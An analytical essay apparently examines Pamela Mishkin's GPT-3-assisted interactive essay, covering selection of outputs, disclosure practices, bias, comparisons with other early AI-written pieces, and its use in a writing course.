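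In a separate test, Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, sometimes even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A grammar edit changed the conclusion to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

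The experiments make it plausible that GPT-3's suggestions affected how Mishkin framed events and which details she kept. They give less support to her claim that it changed the sentences she wrote herself. We can't confirm that claim from her account alone, because there is no version of the essay written without the model to compare it with. She also had a literary reason to notice her writing becoming more like the model's, since the essay is about losing track of which thoughts were hers and which were someone else's.

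### Disclosure and responsibility

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* requires people who publish writing made partly with its models to attribute it to themselves or their company, make the role of AI impossible to miss, and explain in a foreword or similar place how they divided the drafting and editing. They may not present the text as wholly human-made or wholly machine-made, and a human "must take ultimate responsibility" for it. OpenAI also offers a stock statement that the author generated a draft in part with GPT-3 and then "reviewed, edited, and revised the language to their own liking".

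The policy is undated. A blogger at Balloon Juice used a nearly identical statement as a "mandatory disclaimer" in a post that can be dated from readers' comments to mid-2021, a few months after the essay. The rules may have been different in March, and they may not have applied in the same way to an OpenAI employee, so they are more useful for comparison than for judging whether Mishkin complied.

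Mishkin's disclosure is more detailed than OpenAI's policy requires. She marks individual phrases and describes her prompts and settings, while OpenAI's stock statement would cover a whole book in two sentences. The statement also describes an author revising the model's draft until she likes it. Mishkin often revised her own text instead, until she liked what the model did with it. An author could use the statement honestly without disclosing that kind of revision.

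Mishkin seems to take the opposite approach to responsibility from the policy. She writes that she is explaining the model's influence "precisely to get off the hook for what is written here." The line sounds partly like a joke, and the explanation is a poor way to escape blame because she admits that is its purpose. She then worries about publication because Omar has told her he can't wait to learn the truth from what she writes, and because GPT-3 has generated text saying that her writing sounds like a young woman or a teen magazine.

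GPT-3's influence is a better excuse for the essay's style than for any factual errors. If months of work with the model made Mishkin's prose more clichéd, readers might reasonably blame her less for the clichés, though she still chose to publish them. Influence excuses people most when they are unaware of it or unable to resist it, as many of the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment may have been. Mishkin knew that the model was pulling her away from what had happened, which gave her more reason to check what she wrote about Omar, and she had time to revise, an editor to help and her own memory to consult.

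Mishkin later co-wrote a more general account of what people owe one another when they communicate with AI. In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) warn that undisclosed use of AI endangers trust because people cannot tell what a human wrote. They want people to be able to identify a message's context, including who produced it and how. One of their historical examples is the colophon, a note in a printed book about its publisher, date and place of printing. Mishkin's notes on her method give readers similar information about the essay.

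Jain and colleagues also want people to be able to keep what they say from spreading beyond its intended context. They observe that close friends usually assume that what they tell each other about their personal lives will not be shared widely. The essay shows strangers Omar's side of several private conversations, though he knew that Mishkin was writing and she concealed his identity. GPT-3 had no part in the decision to publish those conversations, so its influence on her prose does not reduce her responsibility for publishing them.

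## What the selected outputs prove, and how the essay was received

Each GPT-3 line in the essay proves that the model could produce it from Mishkin's prompt at her settings. Readers can't judge from these lines how often the model wrote that well or that badly, because Mishkin selected them. She acknowledges the selection in The Pudding and says she chose outputs to demonstrate "particular aspects of the model" and what it had taught her about her relationship.

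### What a chosen sample can establish

Selection can hide a large difference in quality between models. An early user who generated poems with GPT-3 in June 2020 estimated that, once the prompt worked, about one in three to five was worth showing. With GPT-2, the same user had read 50 to 100 poems for each one selected. At those rates, someone collecting 40 good poems would have to read 120 to 200 from GPT-3 or 2,000 to 4,000 from GPT-2, yet the two collections might look much alike.

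The estimate reflects one person's taste and leaves out the outputs wasted while that person was still working on the prompt. It is also a poor guide to Mishkin's rate, because a poem only has to please, while her phrases had to fit a gap in a sentence and her continuations had to fit a story. She gives no ratio, so readers can't tell how many outputs she read for each one she printed.

Readers can't repeat Mishkin's work, because she later edited some of the prompts. The breezy tone of Omar's "Sup?" may be GPT-3's own, or it may have come from a phrase that Mishkin later cut from the prompt. It's also unclear from her note on method whether she edited any of the generated text.

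Failures are hard to interpret too, since a model that answers one prompt badly may answer another well. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, looked for questions GPT-3 would get wrong using AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, which solved half of them. So although Mishkin's prompts didn't produce a reference to "American Boy", a different prompt might have.

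Mishkin worked for the company that made GPT-3, and she says so when she introduces the model. Many of the outputs she chose are loops and wrong guesses, though readers might expect an employee to choose flattering ones. Choosing failures also misrepresents the model. She lowered the temperature to get the loops, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-3 repeated itself more often than it did at her usual settings.

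A few months later, the same publication tried GPT-3 on a task with a public score, *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest. Readers send in thousands of captions, and other readers vote on how funny they are. The Pudding (2022) entered ten contests between May and September 2021, with Mishkin as its adviser on GPT-3. One caption reached the top 200, at 184th out of 7,076.

The article about the project opens with a caption the team calls a masterpiece. A couple sit on a sofa while men with metal detectors sweep the floor around them, and the woman says, "Don't worry, dear. It's just the magnetism of my personality." The team never entered that caption, but anyone who saw only that caption would probably expect GPT-3 to have done better in the contests than it did.

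For one of the attempts, Mishkin suggested discussing the cartoon with GPT-3 as if it were a chatbot, a method that had produced what The Pudding calls "compelling responses" when she wrote about Omar for her essay. GPT-3 produced a question about whether the knight in the cartoon was bringing ice cream, and its caption finished 6,213th out of 6,526, the worst of the ten. One caption can't show that the method is bad, and a model that helps with an essay may still write poor captions. Still, the method had looked better in selected outputs than it did in a vote. Readers of the essay wouldn't know that Mishkin had used it, because her note describes only the two main forms her prompts took, and neither is a chat.

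The contest project also shows that disclosing a selection takes little extra reporting. The Pudding's *Attempt #1* gives the full prompt, the model's name and all three captions it generated for a cartoon of a picnic under angry clouds. The team entered "I'm sorry about this whole climate change thing", which 25% of readers found funny. The other two captions amused 12% and 7%. The three average about 15%, so choosing the best one made the model look considerably funnier than it usually was.

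The ten ranks measure GPT-3's ability imperfectly, because the cartoon and the method changed each time, and people who knew the competition well helped rework the captions for the last two contests. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, turned "He eats the books" into "He eats this stuff up." Mishkin's more basic objection was that the captions in this contest aren't funny. The team came to agree that the voters were rewarding cleverness.

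In The Pudding's *AI Makes a Pudding Story* (2024), Russell Samora and Michelle Pera-McGhee tested whether AI could make a whole data story by itself and answered, "Technically… yes". In a passage that FlowingData quotes, they compared such work to an IKEA table beside an artisan's. AI has improved since then. In a 2026 test described in The Decoder's *Data2Story turns a CSV file into a verified interactive news article*, 53 readers rated stories by a team of AI agents above human originals, some of them from The Pudding.

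### Toxic output and bias

Mishkin warns that GPT-3 learned the toxicity of the internet forums in its training data. She writes that such biases do real harm once a model is in use, and that "there is significant work to do" despite OpenAI's rules for users and its content filter. She recommends two papers on the dangers. One, which she cites as "Bender, Gebru et. al.", is almost certainly *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. It argues, among other things, that models trained on huge amounts of web text absorb the prejudices in it. The other is the original GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues report their own tests for bias.

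She also left out harmful outputs to spare her readers. This is considerate, but readers learn of one of GPT-3's most serious faults without seeing it. Someone who judged the model only by the outputs in the essay would probably think it repetitive and sentimental but harmless. Mishkin could have given an idea of how common harmful outputs were by saying how many she rejected.

Mishkin raises bias again in her Author's Note, where she admits to scoffing at GPT-3's labels for her writing, a young woman and a teen magazine. She hopes she does so only because she knows of "the model's internalized misogyny". Internalized misogyny usually means prejudice against women that women themselves have absorbed. Here it presumably means that GPT-3 learned from its training text to associate young women's writing with lower quality.

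The two labels are weak evidence of prejudice. Neither is an insult in itself, and Mishkin was writing about a young woman's love life. To test for it, someone would have to give the model the same passage under a woman's name and a man's, run each version many times, and compare the descriptions.

The closest the essay comes to showing bias may be GPT-3's guess about make-up artists and Mishkin's dream job, which she presents simply as a mistake. If the prompt had been about a man called Paul, the model might have been less likely to mention make-up. One output isn't enough to tell, and the prompt, which Mishkin doesn't print, may itself have pointed the model towards make-up.

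### Other early pieces written with GPT-3

Mishkin was early, but others had already published text by language models, including love stories by GPT-3. In October 2019, John Seabrook published GPT-2's continuations of *New Yorker* articles in that magazine. In September 2020, *The Guardian* published an opinion piece under GPT-3's name. Its editors had asked the model for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI.

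In December 2020, *What does AI think about love?* (Metz, 2020) printed two stories that GPT-3 had written in the style of Modern Love, a *New York Times* column of personal essays about relationships. Both came from the same prompt, which introduced a column about how Frances met her husband, Dean. In one, Dean orders a glass of water in a singles bar. In the other, the couple meet at a bar in Brooklyn, go out for dinner, then drinks, and then "dinner and drinks and dinner and drinks" until the output ends. So three months before Mishkin's essay came out, readers could have seen GPT-3 write a stock romance and get stuck repeating itself.

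On 9 August 2021, five months after Mishkin's essay, The Believer published "Ghosts", in which the novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara used GPT-3 to write about her sister's death. The two pieces differ in how people selected and edited the model's words.

| Piece | Selection | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian*, September 2020 | Passages from eight outputs | Editors cut and reordered lines and paragraphs |
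| Metz, December 2020 | Two love stories from dozens | None |
| Mishkin, March 2021 | Chosen from an unstated number | Combined with her own prose, some of which she edited after using it as a prompt |
| Vara, August 2021 | Nine stories from successive prompts | A few stories shortened and some paragraph breaks added |

*The Guardian*'s article is good evidence that GPT-3 could write coherent paragraphs, but poor evidence that it could organise an argument, because the editors chose the order and what to leave out. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, called it "a human-made collage of machine-generated words". *The Guardian* disclosed the editing in a note below the text, and Futurism reported experts' concern that the presentation could mislead the public about an already overhyped technology. The newspaper also said the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds. That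 may be true, but human columnists don't usually submit eight drafts for the editor to combine. To its credit, *The Guardian* did say how many drafts it used, which Mishkin does not.

"Ghosts" has a simpler arrangement. Vara wrote the opening of each of the nine stories, printed her sentences in bold, and let GPT-3 write the rest. She left its "inconsistencies and untruths" in place. As she recalls in *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023), the model's first story ended with her sister "doing great now", and Vara realised she had to tell it her sister had died. In the next output, Vara was a runner who raised money for a cancer charity. Each time, she deleted the model's text, wrote more of her own and tried again. On the fourth or fifth attempt, its language about grief began to feel truer.

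Readers of "Ghosts" can compare each prompt with GPT-3's output and see the stories change as Vara adds more of what happened. Mishkin's page mixes prompt, output and later revision too closely for readers to do the same. Light editing doesn't rule out selection, though, since a writer can choose one output from twenty and print it unchanged.

Selecting outputs doesn't make the text true either. In one story, Vara's sister takes her hand at a red light, and the narrator says that this is the hand she is writing with. Longreads reported in 2023 that Vara thought GPT-3 had written the essay's best lines, including this one. But the scene never happened, as she explains in Counter Craft's *Processing*, a 2025 interview, and for her that made even a good line insufficient. She says the model's falsehoods pushed her to write against them, and that the essay became truer as she did. Mishkin had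 much the same experience when she rejected GPT-3's endings and wrote her own.

Even when a type style marks generated words, readers can't tell whether those words are true. One swappable phrase has Mishkin and Omar fumbling their way through a college bar crawl. Readers know that GPT-3 may have supplied the phrase, but not whether the couple went on a bar crawl.

### Notices and classroom use

The essay drew friendly but brief notices. FlowingData gave it a few sentences. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter about AI, recommended it in its *Cool Things links* as "a lovely, very Pudding-like project" that also explains many of the limitations of language models. Longform, which collected links to long nonfiction, listed the essay with the passage in which Mishkin wonders whether she could turn GPT-3 into Omar or a stranger. The early user who estimated the rate for poems links to it from a large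 online collection of GPT-3's writing. The podcast DevDiscuss included it in the show notes for an interview with two journalists from The Pudding, which published the essay.

None of these recommendations discusses how many outputs Mishkin discarded or whether her explanations of the model are correct. If any critic wrote a long review of the essay, it is hard to find.

"Ghosts" had a much larger audience. It went viral, and it later appeared in *Best American Essays 2022*, according to Literary Hub's *Chatbot vs. Writer*. Longreads' September 2021 list of five recommended stories about AI and writing included "Ghosts", *The Guardian*'s article and a report on a man who had built a GPT-3 chatbot of his dead fiancée, but not Mishkin's essay. The omission is little evidence of the essay's quality, since a list of five leaves out nearly everything. Her essay may also have been harder to share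 because its swappable phrases and branching plots need a browser, whereas "Ghosts" can be reprinted in a paper anthology.

Marc Watkins, a lecturer in writing at the University of Mississippi, taught "Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart" in autumn 2023 in a first-year writing course and an introduction to digital media studies. The assignment, which he describes in full in *From Consumer to Creator*, takes two class periods. Students first read the essay and the Author's Note, paying attention to what the interactive features add and what Mishkin thinks of the technology. They then discuss in groups what she means by "the power of suggestion", how writing with GPT-3 compares with having an editor, and how "internalized misogyny" might affect a model's output.

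Next, each student writes a story with AI Dungeon, the game Marcus and Davis used. The student chooses a premise, exchanges at least five to ten turns with the program, and posts the result for classmates to discuss. Finally, students reflect on whether AI is a tool, a collaborator or something else. Watkins quotes Mishkin's complaint that her writing had started to sound like GPT-3 and asks students how they would keep their own ideas and voice in a similar project.

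Watkins doesn't describe the students' answers or stories, so the assignment is evidence that the essay suits a classroom but not that it changed anyone's understanding of AI. He also prepared a shorter handout for a teachers' course, *Teaching AI Literacy with "Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart"*, which keeps the reading and most of the questions but omits the AI Dungeon exercise.

In that exercise, students see the model's dull and broken replies as well as the good ones, while readers of Mishkin's essay see only what she kept. Watkins asks students to hand in only the finished story. If they also saved the replies they rejected, the class could calculate the ratio of kept to rejected replies, which Mishkin doesn't give for her essay.
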